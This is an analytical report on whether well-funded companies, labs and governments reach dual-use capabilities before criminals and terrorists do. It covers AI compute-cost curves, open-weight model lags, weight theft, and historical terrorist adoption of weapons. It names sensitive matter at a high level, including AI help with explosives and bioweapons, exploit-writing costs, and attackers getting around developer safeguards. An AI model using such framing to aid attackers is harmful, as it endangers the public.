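# Do well-resourced legitimate actors reach dual-use capabilities before malicious ones?

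## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A dual-use capability is one that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Finding software flaws is an example, because companies look for flaws to repair them and criminals look for the same flaws to break in. People who write about such capabilities often assume that companies, laboratories, universities and governments will reach a dangerous capability before poorly funded attackers do, because they have money and skilled staff. On this view, anyone who watches these institutions' progress should have time to prepare. A software company, for instance, should be able to find and repair a flaw before criminals exploit it.

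Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy rely on this assumption. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, used a model of computing investment to argue that the biggest spenders will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first. Adler (2025), who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, called the announcement of a powerful new model "a leading indicator that many similar AI models are close behind" in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*. Governments reason in the same way. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run unsupervised. It treats the gap between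 them as "preparation time" for defenders, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) told business leaders how long they had in their *Statement on the AI shift in cyber risk*: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

### Four conditions

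The claim is really four claims, and a useful warning needs all of them:

1. Order: a legitimate actor reaches the capability before the attackers do.
2. Visibility: the people who would have to respond find out.
3. Match: the capability on show is the one an attacker needs.
4. Time: the time left before the first misuse is longer than the response takes.

Well-resourced legitimate actors can reach a capability first without making the public any safer. Suppose a lock maker's engineers find a way to open its locks before burglars do. They may record it in an internal memo that nobody outside the company reads. Their method may require a bench full of instruments and forty undisturbed minutes, which makes it useless to burglars, who are working on a cruder method that the engineers never tried. Or the company may announce the flaw at once but need two years to replace locks that burglars will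 be opening in six months.

Visibility is difficult because a developer does not automatically know what its own model can do. Pilz and colleagues concede that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after wide release, when malicious users have them too. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommended that developers test for such capabilities during training and immediately after it, but admitted that the test methods were at an early stage. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) gives a formal model of the delay between when a system crosses a danger threshold and when testers notice. In one of its scenarios, new models appear safe, but safety testing has been limited and minor concerns are starting to come in. The paper recommends inferring that people are underestimating the risk, perhaps by a lot and with a long delay.

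A developer that knows about a dangerous capability may not disclose it. Adler mentions a rumour that OpenAI had something like its o1 reasoning model in-house for months before the public saw it, and points out that another company may already be using an equally dangerous model without having announced it. Companies have a reason to stay silent because of competition. They may also fear regulators, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* when discussing measurements of the share of AI research that AI performs. Pilz and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about when the "critical period" for defence starts. Their summary says it starts when a developer discovers a harmful capability, but their conclusion says it starts when the developer discloses it. This matters because only the developer can use the time between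 discovery and disclosure.

A demonstration may fail to match a real attack because it falls short of what an attacker needs. In The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks AISI uses, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Nobody defends the simulated company, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so a model that completes the attack has shown less than a criminal would need against a well-guarded target. Biology has a similar gap. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with modest training make and use biological weapons. Adler took this as a serious warning, but allowed that getting laboratory materials might turn out to be a bigger obstacle than know-how.

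Attackers may need far less capability than laboratories are demonstrating. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022), even sophisticated attackers sometimes choose readily available tools, because those tools still work and make it harder to tell who is behind the attack. Tracking frontier research will not give warning of attacks like these.

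Whether the lag is long enough depends on how long defenders need. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier in hacking by four to seven months. That is plenty of time to install a software patch, but very little for anything that needs institutional approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that diagnostic AI which already matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years to get through regulators, clinical integration and training. Defences must pass through institutions too, and the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warn that slow patching is especially risky in operational systems with long update cycles. Toner, who favours using the interval to build defences, warns that it may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard.

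### Three kinds of actor

This report divides actors into three groups rather than the usual two, good and bad. A legitimate actor is a company, laboratory, university or government body that works openly or lawfully and does not intend to harm the public. A hostile state intends harm and has a state's money, staff and facilities. A low-resource attacker (a criminal group, a terrorist group or a person acting alone) intends harm but lacks those resources.

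"Low-resource" is a relative term. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a five-tier scale of attackers that RAND first published in 2024. Each tier describes what an attacker can put into one operation.

| Tier | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker | Kind of actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
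| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | Low-resource attacker |
| 2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Low-resource attacker |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Low-resource attacker |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | Hostile state |
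| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Hostile state |

The last column is a rough fit. Tier 3 includes both a syndicate that can spend a million dollars on a single break-in and a disgruntled senior researcher who may have no budget but already has access to sensitive material. Still, the top tier has a thousand times the budget of the third and draws on infrastructure that took decades to build.

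Grouping hostile states with criminal gangs as "malicious actors" spoils the test. The usual argument that legitimate actors come first rests on their resources, which hostile states also have. If a hostile state reaches a capability first, that counts against the claim that legitimate actors lead, but it may even support the argument that money and skill determine who gets there first. Warnings about the two groups also differ in content. After the Five Eyes statement, Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee in the US House of Representatives, told CyberScoop that China was "just months, if not now weeks, away" from matching American frontier AI. Even if he is right, his statement is not evidence about when an extortion gang will have the same capability.

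The categories of legitimate and malicious actor also overlap. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes states without developed programmes that buy commercial hacking tools, vendors that do not always care who their customers are, and governments that work with organised criminals. A capability can therefore pass from a lawful company to a hostile state and then to a gang, without the state or the gang having to develop it. An intelligence agency that is a lawful public body at home also looks like a hostile actor to the country it spies on. Nationality alone therefore cannot determine whether an actor is legitimate or malicious, so the label has to depend on how the actor behaved in the case at hand.

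### Possible, once, reliably, cheaply

"Reaching a capability" can mean at least four things: knowing that something is possible, doing it once, doing it reliably, and doing it cheaply. The same ambiguity arises in AI forecasting, where Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability exists from when it is deployed and when it affects society. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires people to put the machines to work.

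The same events can support several accurate answers about who was ahead and by how much, depending on which milestones are compared. The lock example shows this with invented dates. In January 2020, the maker's engineers work out on paper that the lock's radio code is weak. In July 2020, they open one lock. By January 2021, they can open 19 out of 20 with $20,000 of equipment, and they stop there because they don't need a cheaper method to repair the design. Burglars open their first door in January 2022, after many failures, and by July they have a $50 gadget that opens almost any lock of that model. The engineers' lead over the first burglary is 24 months measured from the work on paper, 18 from the first open lock, and 12 from the reliable method. If the milestone is a cheap tool, the burglars got there first.

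In real measurements, too, the lag depends on what is measured. On short tests of single hacking skills, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed as well as closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a simulated network where a model has to sustain an attack over many steps, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tests, so it treats the longer figure as weaker evidence. For at least one pair of models, the order reverses when price is taken into account. On tasks that both models solved every time, the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. If money is what limits attackers, the open-weight model brought these tasks within their reach before the closed model did.

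### Dating a case

Comparing cases from chemistry, drones and software requires dating them all by the same rule. The first demonstration is the earliest date for which there is evidence that any actor made the capability work, even once. A proof on paper does not count, and the capability does not have to be available as a cheap product. The first harmful use is the earliest date for which there is evidence that a low-resource attacker did harm with the capability or had it ready for use. The lag is the time from a legitimate actor's first demonstration to the first harmful use, and it is negative if the attacker came first. Use by a hostile state is recorded separately and does not count as the first harmful use.

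Write D for the legitimate actor's demonstration, K for the day on which the people who must respond learn of it, H for the first harmful use, and R for the time the response takes. Then:

lag = H − D

warning time = H − K

and the warning is useful only if H − K is greater than R. The lock maker's lag was 18 months, from July 2020 to January 2022. If the company told its customers in October 2021, their warning time was three months, and if replacing the locks takes six, the warning failed despite a comfortable head start.

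The rule slightly favors the claim because it compares a laboratory's first success, which may be a fluke, with an attack, which often needs a method good enough to work outside a laboratory. Where the evidence allows, it also helps to note when each side's method became reliable and when it became cheap.

Many published gaps are not lags in this sense. Adler counts four months from OpenAI's preview of o1 to a roughly equal model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but both companies are legitimate actors. AISI's gap of four to seven months ends when a comparable open-weight model is released, whether or not any criminal uses it. The real lag could be longer, because attackers take time to adopt new tools, or shorter, because they don't have to wait for an open-weight model. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that law enforcement described the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing of January 2025 as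 the first known case in which someone used ChatGPT, a closed product, to build an explosive device.

Relying on the first known dates can make the measured lag too short or too long. Secret programmes make it too short. If a laboratory had the capability two years before anyone outside heard of it, the true lag is two years longer, though the warning time is unchanged because nobody outside could have used those two years. Undetected attacks make the measured lag too long. Breaking Defense also reports that ISIS operatives have consulted AI about homemade bombs. If one of them built a working device with its help before January 2025 and left no trace, the Las Vegas date is too late. This problem is worst for the attackers who matter most, because competent criminals and states are better at hiding their work. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that a state may borrow tools associated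 with criminals so that investigators blame the wrong party, which could lead to a hostile state's attack being counted as the work of a low-resource actor.

The well-known cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because historians and journalists write about capabilities that led to a disaster or a scandal, while few people record the cases in which a company found a flaw and fixed it without further trouble. A few well-known cases can show that attackers sometimes come first, or that a lag of a given length has occurred, but not how often either happens.

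Some capabilities have been demonstrated but have no known misuse, so their lag can only be recorded as a minimum. Leaving them out makes lags look shorter than they are. Suppose laboratories demonstrated three capabilities in 2016, and one was misused in 2018, one in 2020, and one was still unused in 2026. The two completed lags average three years. Including the third at its minimum of ten years raises the average to at least five years and four months. However, the third capability may not be difficult to misuse. Attackers may be unable to use it or may never have wanted to, and the dates alone do not show which.

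## Why the best-funded developers usually come first

One reason attackers might never have used a capability is that they can't afford it. In Pilz and colleagues' model of AI progress, an organisation's spending on training largely determines what its AI models can do, so the biggest spender reaches each new capability first and everyone else follows as prices fall. With one extra step, their model gives a rough estimate of the lag in years. It works less well for attackers who can obtain an AI model without paying to train it.

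### From dollars to performance

Training an AI model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. People in the field call this computing power "compute". A developer who invests i dollars in compute gets b operations:

b = f_h(i)

The function f_h is hardware price performance, which improves as chips become faster or cheaper. The b operations then produce a model with performance p:

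p = f_a(b)

The function f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which improves as researchers find better ways to train. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Chips and algorithms for machine learning have both improved quickly. The price performance of chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

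Such a fall in cost has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper. By 2021, anyone with $5 could train a classifier that used to cost $1,000. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so $1,000 in 2021 could train a better classifier than it could in 2017. Because the same improvements cause both effects, the leaders keep advancing while smaller developers catch up to the leaders' earlier level.

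Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a company that builds AI into its products, has a substantial budget but isn't trying to lead. The third is an individual or small academic group with very little to spend. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold that no one can reach at first. The large investor reaches it after one round of efficiency gains, the secondary actor after a second, and the individual after a third. By then, the large investor is far beyond X and may have found a Capability Y.

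This ordering assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that each actor can use only the models it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions later in the paper.

There is decent evidence that the developers who spend the most on computing power build the most capable models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold at the frontier over the period. Across all 809 models, however, compute accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores, so spending is a much weaker predictor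 of how developers behind the frontier rank.

### How long a smaller budget has to wait

The access effect can be turned into a lag. Suppose a capability costs C dollars when the leader first reaches it, and the cost falls by a factor of k each year. After t years it costs C/k^t. An actor with a budget of B can afford it once C/k^t has fallen to B, which happens when

t = ln(C/B) / ln(k)

Suppose a capability first costs $100 million to develop, the upper end of what GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI, and a crime syndicate has $1 million to spend, the budget listed for one syndicate operation in RAND's five-tier scale. If the cost falls by a factor of 3 each year, the syndicate can afford the capability after ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. If it falls by a factor of 10, the wait is 2 years.

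The delay grows with the logarithm of the funding gap, so having much less money adds relatively little time. A professional hacker with $10,000 has a hundredth of the syndicate's money but waits only twice as long, about 8.4 or 4 years. A hostile state that can put $1 billion into an operation doesn't wait at all.

The formula gives the date when an attacker could afford to train such a model. The first harmful use may come later if the attacker is slow or uninterested, or earlier if the attacker can get the model another way.

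### How fast training costs fall

The answer depends heavily on k, and nobody knows k well. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Cheaper hardware lowers the cost further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses yearly gains of about 1.3-fold for hardware and 3-fold for algorithms, or 3.9-fold combined. At that rate, the syndicate waits 3.4 years.

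The 3-fold figure is probably too low for current models. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In early 2026, Ho gave a new best guess of 10-fold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and said the guess could change from day to day. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reaches a similar number by comparing earlier models with later ones that match them using less compute. The median fall in compute is about 10-fold a year, but individual comparisons range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

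*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes frontier progress, the extent to which better algorithms help the leaders push ahead, from catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The lag formula uses the catch-up rate. For each of a series of benchmark scores, Scher found the least compute any model had used to reach it and fitted a line through the successive records from 2023 to 2025. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. After allowing for other evidence, Scher estimated 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. For example, a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba outperformed a large Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training compute.

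The slopes behind these averages range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which a commenter on the forum LessWrong took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The commenter also pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks. But the commenter ended up not far from the original analysis, agreeing that 3-fold was too low and offering a forecast for September 2026 that implied a fall of about 13-fold in a year.

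Mertens and colleagues found something similar for a modest MMLU-Pro score. Over roughly two years, the compute needed to reach it fell 50-fold among ten major developers, or about 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell close to 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year.

Other measurements are much lower. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a slightly better model for about $73, which means the cost fell about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used results from competitions to train similar models quickly and estimated that algorithms improved only 1.6-fold a year, with the data and model size held fixed.

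Small models may have gained less from algorithmic progress than large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations from a small model, one at a time and together, to measure how much each had contributed. Even counting innovations they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. Much of the rest seems to come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of compute. A 22,000-fold gain over the period works out to 2.5-fold a year, and a 100-fold gain to 1.5-fold. If this is right, the same inventions have helped frontier developers more than developers on small budgets, who would take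 longer to catch up than the headline estimates suggest. But the experiments used tiny models, and as Epoch AI points out, the conclusions extrapolate across five orders of magnitude of compute and leave out later stages of training.

Catching up probably looks so fast partly because of distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. A follower can do this only after somebody has paid to train the larger model, so the leader's success makes it cheaper for others to catch up. The catch-up estimates therefore seem the better guide for a capability that a leading model already has, though they are also the noisiest.

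The table applies each estimate to the same example. The waiting times include a 1.3-fold yearly gain from hardware, except for GPT-2, where the figure is already in dollars.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Years until $1 million buys what first cost $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 6.3 |
| Willison, cost of training GPT-2 | 2.5-fold | 5.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training to 2023 | 3-fold | 3.4 |
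| Epoch AI, all training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1.8 (1.1 to 4.8) |
| Scher, catch-up | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 1.4 (0.8 to 4.8) |

### What lengthens the lag

Leaders don't keep their spending constant. If the leader in the illustration had $1 billion to spend instead of $100 million, it would reach the capability sooner, while the price was still $1 billion. The syndicate would get there no earlier than before, so the lag would grow from 4.2 years to 6.3 if costs fall 3-fold a year, or from 2 years to 3 if they fall 10-fold.

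Leading developers' spending has been rising quickly. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 cost perhaps twenty times as much three years later. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of compute spending at 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, though not all of that was for training. If training budgets rose 4-fold a year while attackers' budgets stayed flat, and the cost of reaching a given capability fell 10-fold a year, attackers would have to wait about seven months longer to afford each year's newest capabilities than they did for the previous year's.

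Leaders also keep their methods to themselves. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips, and their internal teams probably pay less for them than outside customers do. Pilz and colleagues conclude that efficiency gains reach smaller actors late, through leaks, parallel discoveries and employees who change jobs.

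Skill has a similar effect. Among smaller models, Mertens and colleagues found that some developers were up to 61 times more efficient with compute than others. An attacker at the bottom of that range would pay 61 times as much as the best developer for the same capability. This adds 1.8 years to the wait if prices fall 10-fold a year, or 3.7 years if they fall 3-fold. The estimates in the table mostly describe what competent AI companies achieved, so a criminal group would probably have to wait longer.

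### What shortens it

Some dangerous capabilities may never require a frontier budget. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, released the same year. Pilz and colleagues mention it because similar biological design tools could help someone develop a weapon. If a specialised model with such a capability cost a thousandth of the $100 million in the illustration, the syndicate could have paid the $100,000 on the first day.

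Some capabilities have a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on them now gains almost nothing. A ceiling doesn't change the lag, because a smaller actor still reaches a given capability on the same date, but it does reduce the leader's remaining advantage when that actor catches up.

A developer's lead can shrink even without a hard ceiling, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer who always spends $1,000 with one whose spending starts there and grows about 3.6-fold a year. It measures the gap in how well their models predict text. Under the paper's main assumptions, the gap widens for a little over three years and then closes, even though the difference in spending keeps growing. With an older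 estimate of how performance depends on compute, the gap peaks after about ten years.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) showed that this result depends on how performance is measured. If the measure has an upper limit, the gap between leaders and followers always closes eventually. If it has no limit, the gap generally closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. In chess, for example, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so the gap between a phone and a supercomputer has disappeared for anyone who only wants to beat humans, but it remains for anyone who has to play against the supercomputer.

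Many forms of misuse, like beating a human at chess, require only a fixed level of capability. Fogelson and colleagues list reproducing a software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through steps towards a weapon as cases where most of the harm may become possible once a model passes that level. Small developers will eventually reach it, even if the leaders are further ahead by then. Other quantities have no obvious limit, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit or how well an attack adapts to active defenders. On these, a richer defender can keep an advantage for as long as it keeps spending more. Secrecy about algorithms slows the followers, but they still converge with the leaders on any measure with an upper limit, as long as the field shares some progress.

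### What removes it

The lag formula assumes that the attacker has to train a model. A low-resource attacker would more likely use someone else's.

The easiest way for a malicious actor to get a dual-use capability is to pay for a service. Anyone who can open an account with a frontier developer can use its model for far less than the model cost to develop. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Scher cites a study in which language models produced working exploits for about $24 each. At that price, a malicious actor needs only tens of dollars. Their lag behind the developer is the time between the developer discovering the capability and releasing it to customers, plus the time it takes to get around the safeguards. The developer still controls the model, and can refuse requests or close accounts.

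Developers lose that control when they release a model's weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the leading open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. After Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, others could use the model without paying to train it. The attacker no longer has to wait until $1 million buys what used to cost $100 million, only until one well-funded company matches the capability and gives the result away. AISI's figure of four to seven months for open-weight hacking ability, quoted earlier, is well below every wait in the table, in large part because developers choose to publish their weights.

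Theft can bring the lag close to zero. Pilz and colleagues suggest that competitors, states and major terrorist groups might steal model weights. A thief could take a model before its developer has announced it or even finished testing it. Because copying leaves the original in place, the developer may not notice the theft. Barnett argues that once copies exist, it may be impossible to verify that all of them have been deleted.

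The resource argument therefore holds best for an attacker who has to build everything alone, which is rarely an attacker's first choice. How far other attackers lag behind developers depends mostly on when developers release their models and how well they guard them.

### Having a capability without knowing it

Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to encounter dangerous capabilities first because hacking, social manipulation and evading human control probably take a lot of general ability, and the developers with the biggest budgets build the most capable general-purpose models. They allow for exceptions among specialised models and concede that a developer may miss what its model can do.

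The equations describe performance, which rises smoothly and which developers can measure during training. Capabilities are what a model can do in the world, and Pilz and colleagues say these may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. So the equations give some idea of who will own the first model with Capability X, but not of who will notice the capability.

An outsider could well be the first to notice a model's dual-use capability. Individuals and small groups have a broader range of interests than companies do, so once they have access to a model, they try things that its developer never tested. They can also improve the model after pre-training, and Epoch AI found that a single technique for doing so has typically raised performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. A model that was safely below a capability threshold at release could therefore cross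 it months later, when someone running it on their own computer finds a better way to use it.

### Laboratories and weapons programmes

In chemistry, biology and weapons, too, rich organisations get expensive capabilities first. A nuclear weapon, for example, requires an industrial plant to produce the fissile material, even if expertise becomes cheaper. If the cost of a capability falls by only about 5% a year, an organisation with a hundredth of the budget can afford it about 90 years later. But the rich organisations in this case are states with weapons programmes, and some of those states are hostile.

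Training a general-purpose AI model is also unusual because it produces dangerous skills as a by-product. A company that trains a model to be a good programming assistant also makes it better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to. By contrast, a company that makes explosives for mines has no commercial reason to work out how to hide a charge in hand luggage, so a terrorist group with a tiny fraction of its budget may be the only one working on the problem.

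Laboratory work is harder to copy than an AI model. Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole capability once the download finishes, while a stolen laboratory protocol still requires materials, equipment, and enough practice to make the steps work. The routes that remove malicious actors' lag in AI may therefore only shorten it in laboratory work.

Some capabilities are cheap enough from the start that C is already below B. The formula then gives a wait of zero, and who reaches them first depends on who wants them enough to try.

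## How attackers choose and copy technology

Terrorist groups could afford many technologies they never try. Most of their attacks use weapons that have worked for decades. Guns and a few kinds of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last ten years, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from CSIS, a think tank in Washington. When groups change their methods, they usually adapt something other people have already developed. Dolnik's *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns* (2006) reviewed the tactics and weapons terrorists had used, compared four groups in detail, and concluded that their technologies are "never completely new". Rueben Dass, who studied how terrorists took up drones, reached a similar conclusion, according to Small Wars Journal's *Terrorist Innovation Model and Drone Adoption Explained* (2026).

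So legitimate actors will usually have a device before terrorists do, but they won't necessarily be the first to find a harmful use for it.

### Why terrorists seldom invent

CSIS says terrorist groups are conservative about new weapons because a bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce materials, embarrasses the group, and may lead the police to its workshop. By comparison, a company whose prototype fails loses some money. Testing a weapon beforehand is also risky, because each trial gives informers and surveillance teams another chance to notice. Few members are scientists or engineers, so a group's technical ability may depend on who happens to join.

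*Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect* (Rasmussen and Hafez, 2010) summarises a workshop at which experts examined seven cases of terrorist innovation. The experts agreed that larger or richer groups innovate more easily, which supports the resource argument. They also agreed that groups mostly innovate to get around an obstacle, and do so by combining older methods. ETA, the Basque separatist group, considered kidnapping the Spanish prime minister, Luis Carrero Blanco, and later considered shooting him, but neither plan was practical. Its members remembered that ten comrades had tunnelled out of a prison in 1969. They dug a tunnel under the street he took to and from mass, and in December 1973 they blew up his car. The September 11 attackers combined two familiar methods, hijacking and suicide bombing. Monitoring the progress of research laboratories would not have warned of either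 attack.

Martha Crenshaw, a terrorism scholar at Stanford, told the workshop that terrorist innovation isn't rare and only looks rare to people who don't count new combinations of old methods. This is partly a dispute about the word "innovation", but the definition affects who counts as first. Terrorists are almost never the first to develop a new device, but they are sometimes the first to find a new way to use old ones.

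Groups that attempt more radical innovation tend to have an emotional reason. Dolnik compared four groups, including Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made nerve gas, and found that the best predictor was a fascination with a particular weapon or with innovation itself. Without such a fascination, groups under pressure tended to attack more often or choose different targets.

### Which technologies spread

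In the book *Power to the People*, security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin studied which technologies violent groups adopt. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review of the book, lists the traits Cronin found. The technologies are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry, easy to hide and effective. They also tend to work in many settings, combine well with other technologies, carry symbolic weight and lend themselves to unexpected uses. Another review, from Air University Press, includes "no longer cutting-edge" among the traits. If violent groups adopt only mature technologies, somebody else has always had them first, so this trait makes the usual order part of the theory.

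The Kalashnikov rifle has most of these traits. It is light, simple and very reliable, and factories in the Warsaw Pact countries, Egypt and China made so many that insurgents could match government troops in close fighting.

Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, distinguishes closed periods of innovation from open ones. Military innovation was closed for most of the twentieth century, when governments developed nuclear weapons, radar and jet fighters in expensive programmes and restricted who could have them. In an open period, companies sell new technologies to anyone, and hobbyists find uses that the inventors never considered. The late nineteenth century was an open period, when Marconi built a radio in an attic and anyone could buy dynamite. Cronin dates the current open period from 1993, when the US government began to release its information technologies for commercial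 development. Cronin argues in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* that today's potentially lethal digital technologies have more in common with dynamite than with nuclear weapons.

Frontier AI falls between the two because a leading model is expensive to build but cheap to use. Cronin's traits therefore do little to help predict who will build such a model first, but are more useful for predicting how quickly others will use it.

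Some evidence suggests that access matters. Hammes reports Cronin's finding that the vast majority of 1,291 bombings in the dynamite era took place within 150 miles of an explosives factory, although factories and bombers may both have clustered around cities. Nobody has properly tested the list of traits, or Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman's earlier list, MURDEROUS (multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe). Cronin's main historical cases, dynamite and the Kalashnikov, both spread, and a proper test would also need technologies with the same traits that violent groups ignored. Data are also scarce, as *Measuring Tactical Innovation in Terrorist Attacks* points out.

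### Uses that designers did not intend

Whether a technology is useful to an attacker depends on the attacker as well as the technology. The psychologist James Gibson used the term "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. A tree can offer food, a lookout or an escape from predators. Tools also have affordances, some of which their designers may not know about. The Memopark was a Swiss timer designed to remind motorists when their parking was about to expire. In the 1970s, the Provisional IRA, an Irish republican armed group, found that it was a cheap and reliable component for bombs. When the IRA tried to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984, its bomb maker used a timer from a video recorder.

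Who came first in the parking-timer case depends on how the capability is defined. Armies had delayed-action fuses decades before the IRA, but the IRA may have been the first to set off a bomb after a delay using an innocent-looking part from a shop. This narrower definition is more relevant to anyone trying to stop the bombs, because a ban on military fuses would not have affected parking timers.

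Military professionals also miss such uses. Hammes notes that throughout the 2000s, military forces failed to anticipate that insurgents would set off roadside bombs with mobile phones and garage-door openers.

Attackers can also think a tool is useful when it is actually unreliable or needs skills they don't have. Such mistakes lengthen the lag and give cautious groups another reason to wait until someone else has shown that a tool works.

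### Why a $150 weapon spread slowly

A weapon can be cheap and still be hard to adopt. By an often-quoted estimate, the materials for a suicide bomb cost about $150, so almost any terrorist group can afford one. If cost were the only barrier, groups could adopt the tactic immediately, yet most have never carried out a suicide attack. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* tries to explain why. Suicide bombing is a tactic rather than a dual-use technology, but because the materials cost so little, it is a good test of what other barriers hold groups back.

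Horowitz argues that adopting a new method takes money and organisational capital, a group's capacity to change how it recruits, trains and commands its members. It may also take tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice or from a teacher and find hard to write down. A group that takes up suicide bombing, for example, has to persuade people to kill themselves, train them differently and keep replacing them. Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but before it bombed two US embassies in East Africa in 1998, it sent some members to learn from Hezbollah, despite the two groups' religious differences. Hezbollah, a Lebanese group, had run the first modern campaign of suicide bombings in the early 1980s.

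To test the argument, Horowitz took a list of 823 terrorist groups and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, including many that never used suicide attacks. Horowitz then estimated how a group's chance of adopting suicide attacks varied with its age, motivation, location and links to al-Qaeda. The analysis included age on the theory that older groups have more entrenched routines and more commanders whose standing depends on the old methods.

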